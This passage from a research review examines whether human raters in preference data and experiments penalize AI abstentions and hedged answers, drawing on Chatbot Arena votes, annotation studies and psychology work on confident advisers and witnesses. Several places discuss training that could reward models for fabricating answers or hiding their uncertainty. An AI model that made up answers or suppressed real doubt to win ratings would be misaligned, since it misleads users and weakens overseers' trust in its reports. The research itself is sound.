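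The votes also don't record whether the other model was right, so the data doesn't separate a penalty for candor from a reasonable preference for a correct answer. If one model says it doesn't know and the other answers correctly, the user should vote for the answer. But if the other model makes up a gold price, a vote for that response is exactly what critics of RLHF worry about.

After controlling for which models were competing, response length, and how closely responses matched the prompt, Pasch still found that technical refusals won 21 percentage points less often than normal responses, and ethical refusals 37 points less often. This makes it less likely that technical refusals lose only because they are short or come from weaker models. The estimate does not separate honest abstentions that lost to correct answers from those that lost to fabrications.

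Wording made a modest difference here too. Technical refusals won 2.5 percentage points more often for each standard deviation increase in similarity of meaning to the prompt. Their length had no reliable effect, although longer ethical refusals did noticeably better. So addressing the question may help an abstention a little, but making it longer probably won't.

Arena users volunteer and vote for their own reasons, so they may not represent users in general, let alone paid annotators. But annotators also dislike missing answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), whether a response refused to answer contributed more to its overall quality score than whether it contained factual errors.

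### When a wrong answer costs something

Nahar and colleagues paid everyone who completed the study $2.94, however they rated the responses. Participants did not have to act on anything they read. They learned only at the end that some answers had been false, and the debriefing gave one example without going through the answers they had seen. Believing a false answer therefore had no consequences for them, whereas an abstention left them without an answer. Someone who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together could be harmed by believing a false answer.

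The instructions said that the study was about judging accuracy, which should, if anything, have made participants harder on false answers. Trained annotators may have stricter instructions, more time, or permission to look things up, and any of these could change the result. They are also asked to judge quality by a set of rules rather than report how satisfied they feel.

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed pairs of ChatGPT responses about recent events to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The instructions removed one source of doubt by telling participants that in one response ChatGPT admits it may not know, and in the other it "provides false information". The 71 participants made five choices each and reportedly chose the false response 69.6% of the time.

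This would be much stronger evidence than a preference for believable errors, but the paper reports it inconsistently. Its breakdown by gender assigns the 247 choices behind that figure to the admission of ignorance and the other 108 to the false response, so one set of labels must be reversed. The error is more likely in the breakdown, since the text and the abstract both support the reported direction, but I would not rely much on this number.

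A second experiment, with 80 participants, added a penalty for wrong answers. After choosing a response, participants had to say whether a sentence in it was true or false, and those who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds before correcting themselves. They still chose the false response 68.25% of the time. But the delay penalized only misjudging the sentence, so anyone who remembered that the response was false could choose it, mark the sentence as false and carry on without waiting. Those who chose the false response judged the sentence correctly in 85% of cases.

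The same participants rejected the idea that ChatGPT should provide information even if it is incorrect, with an average agreement of 1.25 out of 5. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare them to people who value healthy food but choose junk food. The mismatch could also mean that some participants misunderstood the task or clicked through it quickly. Either way, asking people whether they value honesty is a poor guide to which response they will pick.

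In an earlier experiment on an abstaining classifier, wrong suggestions seriously harmed people's work. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 participants to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from what they believed was software. On the ten ambiguous phrases, the software gave one group correct suggestions and another wrong ones, and abstained for the third.

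| Software's behavior on ambiguous phrases | Participants' own accuracy | Rated performance (1–7) | Rated trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 76% | 6.00 | 5.78 |
| Abstention | 69% | 5.89 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Participants were 27 percentage points less accurate when the software gave wrong suggestions than when it abstained. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the software's performance or trustworthiness. This gives some reason to think raters don't penalize abstention, and it matches the stable overall ratings that Nahar and colleagues found three years later. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest penalty. Participants could also label the phrase themselves when the software abstained, whereas a person who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question usually can't answer it without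 help.

Less encouragingly, the software misled people, yet 56% of the group given wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them. Participants received flat pay, and Papenmeier and colleagues describe no feedback on their errors. Harm that people never notice can't lead them to rate an abstention more favorably than a mistake.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people difficult questions about film details and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could consult an AI system that was usually wrong. Some versions used money to make the cost of a wrong answer more noticeable. Participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. These experiments measured how often people themselves said "I don't know", not how they rated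 an AI that said it, so they bear on raters only indirectly.

When the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question, those with access to AI consulted it less, on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. They also declined to answer more often, but the rate rose only from 2% to 8%. Among participants without AI, it rose from 32% to 41%. In an earlier version that mentioned the stakes only once, participants again consulted the AI less but did not decline significantly more often.

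The payoffs help explain why the effect was so small. A right answer earned $0.10 and a wrong one lost $0.10, so answering makes money on average whenever a person's estimate of the chance of being right is above one half. Someone who believes the AI should therefore answer even with money at stake, and participants tended to believe it. In the experiment that measured confidence, those with stakes and access to AI reported about twice as much confidence as those without AI (73.5 against 37.7), although they got only 17% of the answers right.

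Similarly, raters who stand to lose from false answers will probably score abstentions higher only if they already doubt the alternative answer or can find out that it is wrong. None of these experiments had people score an AI's abstentions after they had lost money on its false answers and learned which ones were responsible. Such an experiment would be a much better test of whether people score "I don't know" very low because of a settled preference or only because false answers have had no consequences for them.

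## How raters score a hedged answer

Hedged answers are better than abstentions for testing whether people mark down admitted doubt, because the user still gets an answer. The evidence conflicts. Crowdworkers in one study marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in assertive ones, although the cautious responses contained fewer. In a set of preference datasets, words of doubt are slightly more common in the rejected responses. But annotators who could see the correct answer judged hedged and plain answers almost identically.

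### Errors that crowdworkers miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the models' tone with hidden instructions, including one to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, a second rated their quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

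| Tone of the response | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in exactly the wrong order. They marked more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

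The instructions asked raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But raters earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses for seven types of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. We can't assume that they looked the facts up.

Some crowdworkers may have formed an overall impression first and inferred the errors from it. Hosking and colleagues suspect this because of a separate test, in which they showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also marked it as less factual, though its facts had not changed. A hesitant tone could spoil the overall impression in the same way.

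Cautious responses got the lowest quality ratings, and assertive ones scored slightly above those with no instruction. These ratings don't establish a candor penalty, because the instruction to be cautious changed much more than the tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the responses tended to be shorter. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model under this instruction replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater could mark that down without minding the hesitation. The finding about missed errors is more solid, because it compares two sets of judgments of responses in the same tone, and leaving out refusals doesn't change it much. Its main weakness is that the researchers, who knew their own hypothesis, supplied the "true" error rates.

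Assertiveness and quality were also strongly correlated (0.68). However, the assertiveness question was "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and calling a response persuasive is close to praising it. Hosking and colleagues note that good responses may simply come across as more assertive.

Refusals lowered quality scores more than factual errors did, but this may be because raters missed some of the errors, rather than because they care little about facts. A refusal is obvious, while a factual error takes work to find, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another much more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). Crowdworkers who had just searched the responses for errors also gave quality scores that followed the errors more closely than did those who only rated quality.

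Such ratings may affect how trained models sound. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores in a different way. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models also differ in other respects. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, since it suggests that a model can earn good ratings while sounding less certain.

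### Words of doubt in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied existing rater choices in four datasets used to train an open-source reward model. They searched the datasets for 105 phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and 76 phrases of certainty, such as "I'm confident".

| Text contains | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
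| Words of doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Words of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Words of certainty and words of doubt are both more common in rejected responses. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with words of certainty. They chose text with words of doubt 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with words of certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not toward certainty.

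The first half of that conclusion seems right, and it counts against the common idea that raters reward bluster. The second half is less well supported. Plain text beats doubt and certainty by the same margin, so raters may simply prefer responses that don't comment on their own reliability. The only evidence that doubt does worse than certainty is the 8% difference between them, which fits badly with the other two margins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two kinds of text that lose to plain text equally often should be evenly matched.

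The effect is also small. If "9% less often" means that raters chose the doubtful text 45.5% of the time and the plain text 54.5%, the reward gap is about 0.18. If it means a ratio of 1 to 1.09, the gap is about 0.09. Both are much smaller than the gap of 1.05 for technical refusals in Chatbot Arena. With the illustrative β of 0.1 from earlier, even these gaps would divide the odds of a hedge by between 2.4 and 6 if training fully maximized the reward.

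A more serious problem is that the counts don't account for correctness, and in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%). Suppose a rater judged correctness perfectly, considered nothing else, and flipped a coin when both answers were right or both were wrong. With those error rates, and assuming that errors in the two answers are independent, a hedged answer would win only about 38% of its comparisons with unhedged ones. So a rater indifferent to hedging could produce a much larger gap than the one in the datasets. Correctness could therefore easily explain the gap, but this calculation doesn't show that it does, because the error rates come from newer models and different questions.

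It is also unclear how much of the data records people's reactions to a model's doubt. Zhou and colleagues describe the labels as human, but the name of one dataset, "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", suggests that people may not have made those choices. Another dataset contains summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, mainly of Reddit posts, and "I'm not sure" in such a summary may well express the post writer's doubt. The phrase lists came from models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and Zhou and colleagues warn that other researchers may need to adapt them for different material. The counts pool all four datasets, so a single dataset could account for the result.

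Researchers could get better counts by comparing hedged and unhedged responses that seem equally correct. They could find these pairs with the tool described in *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which uses a language model to label how the responses in a pair differ, including which one "makes more confident statements" and which is more factually correct. When GPT-4.1-mini did the labeling, its agreement with human annotators was 0.85 on the more confident response and 0.82 on the more correct one. But the human annotators had trouble agreeing on whether the confidence label applied to a pair at all, and they can be wrong about the facts, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were.

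The reward model trained on these datasets penalized doubt far more clearly than the counts do, but its scores are not human judgments.

### Annotators with an answer key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark for automated judges that also includes a small test with people. The researchers prepared three versions of 100 answers to factual questions, one plain, one with words of certainty, and one with words of doubt. One hedged version includes the phrase "cannot provide a definitive answer" but still names the actor in question. Only the added phrase differs between versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of that phrase much better than having a model rewrite its answer in a cautious tone would.

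Nine annotators, three for each version, saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. They had instructions not to search for anything.

| Version | Accuracy | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.3% | 0.79 |
| Words of certainty | 87.3% | 0.74 |
| Words of doubt | 87.0% | 0.68 |

With 300 judgments per version, the difference between 87.3% and 87.0% is one judgment. The automated judges in the same study gave hedged answers lower scores, in some cases much lower.

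Accuracy can hide a bias against hedged answers, because annotators who reject too many answers also catch more of the wrong ones. A large bias is unlikely to be hidden here, because about 85% of the benchmark's answers are correct. If hedges had made annotators reject an extra 10 percentage points of all answers, accuracy would have fallen by about 7 points. A smaller bias could have gone unnoticed, since different people judged each version and three people are too few to average out differences in strictness. Annotators may have agreed less on hedged answers because some weren't sure whether a heavily hedged answer counts as an answer, or the difference could be chance.

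The result is also narrower than the researchers' summary that human judges show no bias against such phrases. The annotators judged whether an answer was correct, with an answer key, and never said which answer they would rather receive. Someone can accept that a hedged answer is correct and still prefer the plain one, and preference data record that preference.

### What readers do with hedges

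People rely less on hedged answers, which is useful if the hedges mark answers that are likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured this with a trivia game about obscure capital cities. The 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI agent's response, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on its answer or look it up themselves.

Participants relied on answers that opened with words of certainty 89% of the time and on answers that opened with words of doubt about 10% of the time. They relied on answers with plain openings 86% of the time, so they took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. Milder phrases fell in between, with 44% for "I think it's" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". If training makes models drop their hedges, readers will trust answers a model is unsure of almost as much as answers it says it is certain about.

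These figures also suggest an innocent reason for marking hedged answers down. A person who plans to look the answer up anyway gets less out of the response, so they may rate it lower.

In a second version of the game, participants saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and were told after each round whether they had decided well. They earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half of the answers were wrong. When Marvin sounded certain only when right and doubtful only when wrong, participants made the right decision 97% of the time, and after about 20 rounds they used the hedges almost perfectly.

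Zhou and colleagues then gave other groups five answers with misleading confidence in the first 20 rounds. In one group, Marvin stated five wrong answers with certainty. Participants made the right decision in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although Marvin's wording had become reliable. In another group, Marvin hedged five correct answers. Participants did worse in the miscalibrated rounds, at 66%, but reached 98% in the later ones, so the harm from false confidence lasted longer. Each group had only 25 people, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the worst-scoring fifth to remove careless participants, so ordinary users would probably do worse. They also report that overconfidence made people trust hedged answers more, at 9% compared with 3% in the first version of the game. But elsewhere they put the first version's figure at about 10%, which would mean there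 was no increase.

People in this game had points at stake and found out when they had been misled, and they quickly learned how useful a hedge was. A rater who scores responses without ever finding out which were right can't learn this way.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a similar task to 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who did half of it in English. On average, participants relied on answers worded with certainty about 65% of the time. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge a great deal in conversation, so a listener probably learns less from a hedge. Raters working in Japanese might therefore penalize hedges less too, but Rathi and colleagues measured reliance,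 not ratings.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether it matters which statements are hedged. Their 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person told an AI system which puzzle piece to place. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and said how they would respond. In most conditions they could not see the board. The AI picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

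| What participants had to go on | Accepted wrong pieces | Accepted right pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message plus a description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, plus a hedge on wrong pieces only | 36% | 74% |
| Description, plus a hedge when the AI's own uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |
| Original message, plus a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

With the original message, people could not tell right pieces from wrong ones at all. Hedging all the wrong pieces and no others helped them about as much as seeing the board did, but the researchers had to know which pieces were wrong to place those hedges. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 69% landed on wrong pieces, hardly better than chance, since about 64% of all pieces were wrong. For right pieces that got a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, though this comes from only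 13 recorded turns.

Current models' unprompted hedges are only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Wrong with Confidence* reports a score of 0.56 for how well the models' wording separated the two, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rater can reasonably give such hedges little credit. Penalizing all hedges would still be harmful, because training would then not reward models for hedging more accurately.

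### Can the rater check the answer?

Much of this evidence would be reconciled if the candor penalty depends on whether raters can check the answer. Raters who can see whether an answer is correct don't need other cues, but those who can't may judge it by its tone instead and mark it down for hedging.

The best support comes from comparing the crowdworkers who marked errors for Hosking and colleagues with the annotators in EMBER. Both groups judged correctness rather than preference, so the type of question can't explain why only one was swayed by tone. The EMBER annotators had an answer key, while the crowdworkers had a search engine and little time. The datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined are loosely consistent with this explanation, since they presumably mix responses that raters could check with ones they couldn't, and the overall penalty is small.

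But the two groups also differed in other ways, any of which could have produced the result. The crowdworkers read whole summaries and sets of instructions, where errors are easy to overlook, while EMBER's annotators read short answers. In the crowdworkers' study, the tone ran through the entire response, while in EMBER it depended on one phrase. Poelitz and colleagues came close to a direct test by varying whether people could see the board, but they never combined a visible board with a hedge, so their study can't show whether people stop reacting to hedges once they can see for themselves.

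*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people rated whether AI-generated sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. The assistant's verdicts and confidence scores made people rely on it too much, but search results and selected evidence did not. Telling raters that another model labeled the answer correct may therefore just give them a different cue to rely on.

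If the explanation is right, raters will penalize hedges most on obscure questions, where hedges matter most. The model is more likely to be unsure of the answer to these questions, and the rater is less likely to know it. On easy questions, the rater can spot a correct answer and a good model has little reason to hedge.

### The experiment that would settle it

The fair test outlined earlier would settle this if researchers independently varied correctness, hedging and whether raters had the correct answer. Raters would say which response they prefer or how good each one is, rather than whether it is correct. The two explanations predict different results for raters who have the answer.

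| If raters… | Raters without the answer | Raters with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| use tone as a substitute for checking | Score hedged answers lower | Score hedged answers about the same, or higher when the answer is wrong |
| dislike admitted doubt itself | Score hedged answers lower | Still score hedged answers lower, even when the answer is wrong |

Wrong answers are more informative than correct ones here, as in Fein and colleagues' test of reward models, because a small penalty for hedging a correct answer would fit both explanations.

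Existing studies already contain most of the parts needed to test for a candor penalty. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which studies how people judge a model's written reasoning, assigned a hedged, neutral or confident tone at random, regardless of whether the reasoning contained an error, so hedging was not a real clue to correctness. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the correct answer, compared two anonymous responses and could declare a tie. But their instructions made correctness the primary consideration and used politeness and fluency only to break ties. A test of the candor penalty would have to let raters decide what matters to them, or it would measure how well they follow instructions.

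Raters might penalize hedges because they dislike them or because they reasonably suspect that hedges signal errors. To separate the two, the researchers could add another group of raters who aren't given the correct answer, and tell them that the hedges are random and carry no information. If this group doesn't penalize hedges, the penalty came from raters inferring that hedged answers were more likely to be wrong.

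The experiment would have to be much larger than EMBER's. Suppose raters who don't have the answer choose the plain version 54.5% of the time, the rate given by the more generous reading of the dataset counts, and raters who have the answer choose it half the time. Researchers would need roughly 1,900 independent judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if each person judges many pairs.

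## Whether raters share managers' reasons

Raters and managers may both penalize admitted doubt, but for different reasons, and the reason determines what would reduce the penalty. A manager who resents a challenge to his plan will still resent it after seeing the correct figures. A rater who marks down "I'm not sure" because checking takes too long might stop if someone supplied the answer. Little research on AI responses tests these reasons directly, but psychologists have run many experiments on how people judge human advisers, witnesses and messengers.

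### Four possible causes

Listeners may penalize doubt because it threatens their own decisions or standing, as challenges seemed to do for the people who played managers in Burris's experiment. Doubt may also make the speaker look incompetent, or listeners may be reacting to not getting the answer they wanted. They may also judge accuracy by the speaker's confidence because checking takes effort.

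Reading doubt as a sign of incompetence is easy to confuse with using it to avoid the effort of checking an answer, because both involve inferring something from the doubt. Someone who is only saving effort is guessing whether one answer is right and can stop guessing once the correct answer is available, whereas a judgment of incompetence is about the speaker and can persist after the question is settled.

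| Cause of the penalty | If the rater has the correct answer | If the model gives a reason for its doubt | If the rater later learns of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Penalty remains | Little help, and a strong reason may make the challenge worse | Penalty may remain or grow, because the doubter was right |
| Incompetence | Penalty shrinks, but a hedged correct answer may look like a lucky guess | Helps if the reason lies in the subject and not in the model | Confident errors look worse than hedged ones |
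| Unmet need | Abstentions still lose to correct answers, but not to wrong ones | Helps only if it brings the user closer to an answer | Wrong answers lose their advantage over abstentions |
| Costly checking | Penalty disappears | Helps only if it makes the answer easier to check | Confident errors lose their advantage |

These predictions follow from how the causes work. Several causes can operate at once. For example, an abstention leaves a request unmet and may also make the model look incompetent.

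### Confidence taken for knowledge

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonably well calibrated, and the other's were overconfident. According to Wake Forest University, the advisers assessed 24 stocks, and two-thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser. An adviser's confidence also affected how much the students thought he knew and how often they thought he had been right.

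The advisers had been right equally often. They always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and both were right about 18 of the 24 (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, *Cheap talk and credibility*, 2013). The overconfident adviser just stated probabilities that were 15 percentage points higher, such as 80% when the other said 65%.

Still, the students' preference may have been reasonable. On each of the 18 stocks that the advisers got right, the overconfident adviser had given a higher probability to what happened. Anyone judging one stock at a time would therefore see him do better three times out of four.

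Preference data has the same weakness, because it records which response won but not by how much. Raters who knew every outcome and always chose the closer estimate would choose the overconfident adviser in 18 of 24 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that couldn't predict which calls would turn out right would then score his style about 1.1 higher. So giving raters the answers may stop them from using confidence as a substitute for accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee they will reward calibration.

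Sah and colleagues varied confidence and accuracy separately. In one experiment, 377 participants, mostly students, estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, suggested a weight range for each of five people. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%, and each was right about all five people or none of them.

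Some participants never found out how accurate the advice was, which put them in much the same position as a rater who can't check an answer. They gave confident advisers an average credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 3.20 for unsure ones. They also moved their own estimates 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's suggestion, but only 60% of the way toward an unsure one's. Whether the adviser was right made no significant difference to either result.

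Another group could pay to learn how accurate the advice was, and did so only about 22% of the time. They bought this feedback an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was unsure, but 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Confidence therefore seems to discourage people from checking advice, which would make them less likely to notice a confident adviser's errors.

Declining to pay was often sensible, though, because feedback cost one lottery ticket, participants could earn at most two per photograph, and the feedback arrived only after their final estimate. Confident advisers in this group were more persuasive but didn't get significantly higher credibility ratings. Raters judge responses, and nobody measures how far their beliefs move, so this result is a reason for caution about using the difficulty of checking as an explanation.

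### When errors come to light

A third group learned for free how accurate each piece of advice was. Sah and colleagues had also given free feedback to all 184 participants in an earlier experiment. The average credibility ratings were similar in both:

| Adviser | Earlier experiment | Later experiment, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
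| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Fein and colleagues set out the same order for an unbiased scorer of plain and hedged answers. An accurate adviser scored 0.33 points lower when unsure than when confident in the earlier experiment, and 0.14 points lower in the later one, where the difference could be chance. An inaccurate adviser scored about 0.6 points lower when confident than when unsure in both experiments. Sah and colleagues suggest that participants may have attributed some of the unsure adviser's correct answers to luck, as the incompetence explanation would predict.

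These ratings also suggest, by rough extrapolation, that rating scales could penalize justified doubt less than forced choices do. If the differences carried over to an adviser who was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, confidence would raise the average rating only when the adviser was right more than 65% of the time on the earlier figures, or 81% on the later ones. In pairwise choices by the same well-informed people, confidence would help whenever the adviser was right more than 50% of the time.

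Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, similarly found that errors hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about them. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript, so only about 12 read each version. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than an uncertain one, unless the transcript showed that the witness had made a mistake. Then they trusted the uncertain witness more.

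In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. Participants initially found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. The mistakes were not about the accident, so participants were using them to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about whether it is.

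That evidence may not help if the speaker never puts the confidence into words. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had 444 people choose a partner for a task with prize money at stake. Some read statements from two candidates, one who said he had done excellently in a practice round and one who said he had probably scored below average. Of these, 68% at first chose the confident candidate. After learning that both had scored below average, 60% chose the cautious one.

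Other participants watched videos in which the candidates showed confidence or caution only through posture and tone of voice. At first, 69% of these participants chose the confident candidate, and 67% still did after seeing the poor scores. The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability, since a candidate who only looked and sounded confident never claimed to have done well.

Plain answers may benefit in a similar way, because a model that says "State College" has not claimed to be certain. However, a plain answer is still a claim that can turn out to be false, and a confident manner did backfire in these experiments when it was clearly tied to such a claim. So it is hard to predict whether raters who discover an error would forgive a plain answer more readily than one that claims certainty.

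### An unsure adviser and an uncertain event

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" (as in "I'm not sure who will win") less favorably than confident ones. But they didn't dislike advisers who gave a probability (as in "there is a 57% chance that Chicago will win") or a range, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another.

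According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), people in most of the studies predicted basketball or baseball games on the day they were played, using advice based on betting odds. The researchers varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice, so an adviser could be confident that the outcome was uncertain.

| Wording | Rating compared with "The Chicago Cubs will win the game" |
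|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that…" | About the same |
| "[The team] will probably win the game" | Lower |

Participants gave lower ratings when an adviser opened with "I am not sure but…", whatever advice followed. But when they chose directly between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave an approximate probability, about 82% chose the one who gave the probability.

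This counts against a general dislike of uncertainty and fits the incompetence explanation better, because participants minded when the adviser seemed unsure but not when the game was unpredictable. It also suggests that a model could admit doubt with less of a penalty by stating a probability. Participants rated "I am X% confident" no worse than certain advice, even though it describes the speaker's own knowledge, as "I'm not sure" does. The low rating for "probably" is harder to explain, since that word describes the game and not the adviser. Perhaps people read it as vague, or a number may sound more expert.

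Doubt is harder to excuse on factual questions than on ball games, because a game could go either way, while any doubt about a settled fact, such as the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850, must be the speaker's. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but not when the situation is highly certain. How people rate forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to how they would rate doubt about facts. The result also suggests that using more reflective raters would not be enough to remove the penalty on questions with a known answer.

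### Innocent messengers

People can dislike someone who delivers bad news even when that person poses no threat and doesn't lack skill. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports 11 experiments on this. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes one in which a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, and a colleague just read it out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did.

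In another, participants imagined getting skin biopsy results from one nurse while a second nurse was there to schedule a follow-up. Bad news lowered their liking for the nurse who delivered it, but not for the other nurse.

John and colleagues attribute the dislike of people who deliver bad news partly to a desire to make sense of chance events. In a bet on whether the next day's main *Wall Street Journal* headline would have an odd or even number of words, losers thought the assistant who told them the result had wanted them to lose. The dislike was weaker when people knew the messenger meant well.

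An explanation can also backfire. Participants who imagined a three-hour flight delay liked the staff member who announced it even less if another plane had taken their departure slot. This reason explained the delay but made it seem unfair. A model's reason for abstaining might likewise help only if it makes abstaining seem sensible, and "I found conflicting information" may not do that if the user thinks the question is easy.

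These experiments show that people can think less of someone who delivers bad news even when their own status is not at stake. The experiments mainly measured likeability, and a rater may dislike a model but still score its response fairly. However, one experiment also found that people judged bearers of bad news less competent. The messengers in these experiments were blameless, whereas a model that abstains is reporting its own limitation, so raters have better reason to mark it down.

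### Where the comparison with managers holds

A manager has usually approved the plan that an employee criticizes, but a rater has no policy to defend, so threat is a much less plausible cause of the candor penalty among raters. It is still possible, because the people in Burris's experiment had no real policy to defend either and still found the challenger more threatening. However, they had been asked to think like managers, and raters normally are not. Threat seems most likely when the model doubts an opinion in the user's prompt, or when an annotator is already sure of a different answer. The experiments on abstentions and hedges used mostly neutral questions, so they provide little evidence about these cases.

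Because raters have no continuing relationship with a model, they can't hold a grudge against it for embarrassing them last month, but they also can't learn that its warnings are usually right. Sah and colleagues' participants forgave cautious advisers after seeing each adviser's accuracy over several rounds. Raters who compare anonymous responses to unrelated prompts never see such a record.

The comparison is weakest on the speaker's side. An employee may stay silent out of fear, which a manager can try to reduce with reassurance. Training favors whatever scored well, so it can make a model admit doubt less often even if the model fears nothing. A low score has the same effect on the model whether it came from irritation, disappointment or a reasonable guess that the answer was wrong. Developers still need to know the cause, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

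The clearest similarity between raters and managers is that both hear an admission of doubt immediately but discover a hidden error late or never. A manager who rewards a confident project leader may learn six months later, after paying the bonus, that the project was failing. A paid annotator usually never learns of the error, because he moves on to the next item and someone else relies on the answer. An app user may eventually discover the mistake, but only after voting on the answer.

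The incentive to hide doubt may in one respect be stronger in AI training than in most offices, because managers, unlike raters, have to live with some of the failures they didn't hear about. The problem would remain even if raters were perfectly secure and well-meaning, because it comes from what they know when they give the score.

### Which causes fit the evidence

An unmet need for an answer seems the most likely main reason people dislike abstentions. It would explain why participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with believable false answers, and why giving a reason for abstaining only partly helped. Perceived incompetence fits less well, because abstaining did not reliably lower the system's overall rating, which covered competence. Citing conflicting information also worked no better than citing a lack of information, although a conflict puts more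 of the blame on the topic. People who particularly dislike ambiguity were an exception, perhaps because the lack of an answer also damaged their view of the system.

An unmet need can explain only a small penalty for hedged answers. The adviser and witness experiments suggest that people infer accuracy from confidence, at least to some extent. People relied on confidence when they had nothing better, and mostly stopped when they could see who was right. EMBER's annotators, who had the correct answers, also showed almost no bias against hedges, though they were judging correctness rather than preference.

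We can't yet tell from the evidence whether people penalize admitted uncertainty because checking takes effort or because they see it as a sign of incompetence. Sah and colleagues' results when feedback was unavailable fit both explanations, and Gaertig and Simmons's results support the incompetence explanation mainly for forecasts. Participants in the adviser experiments were also mostly rating the speaker rather than scoring a response, and they may hold people to different standards from software, which some users expect to know everything.

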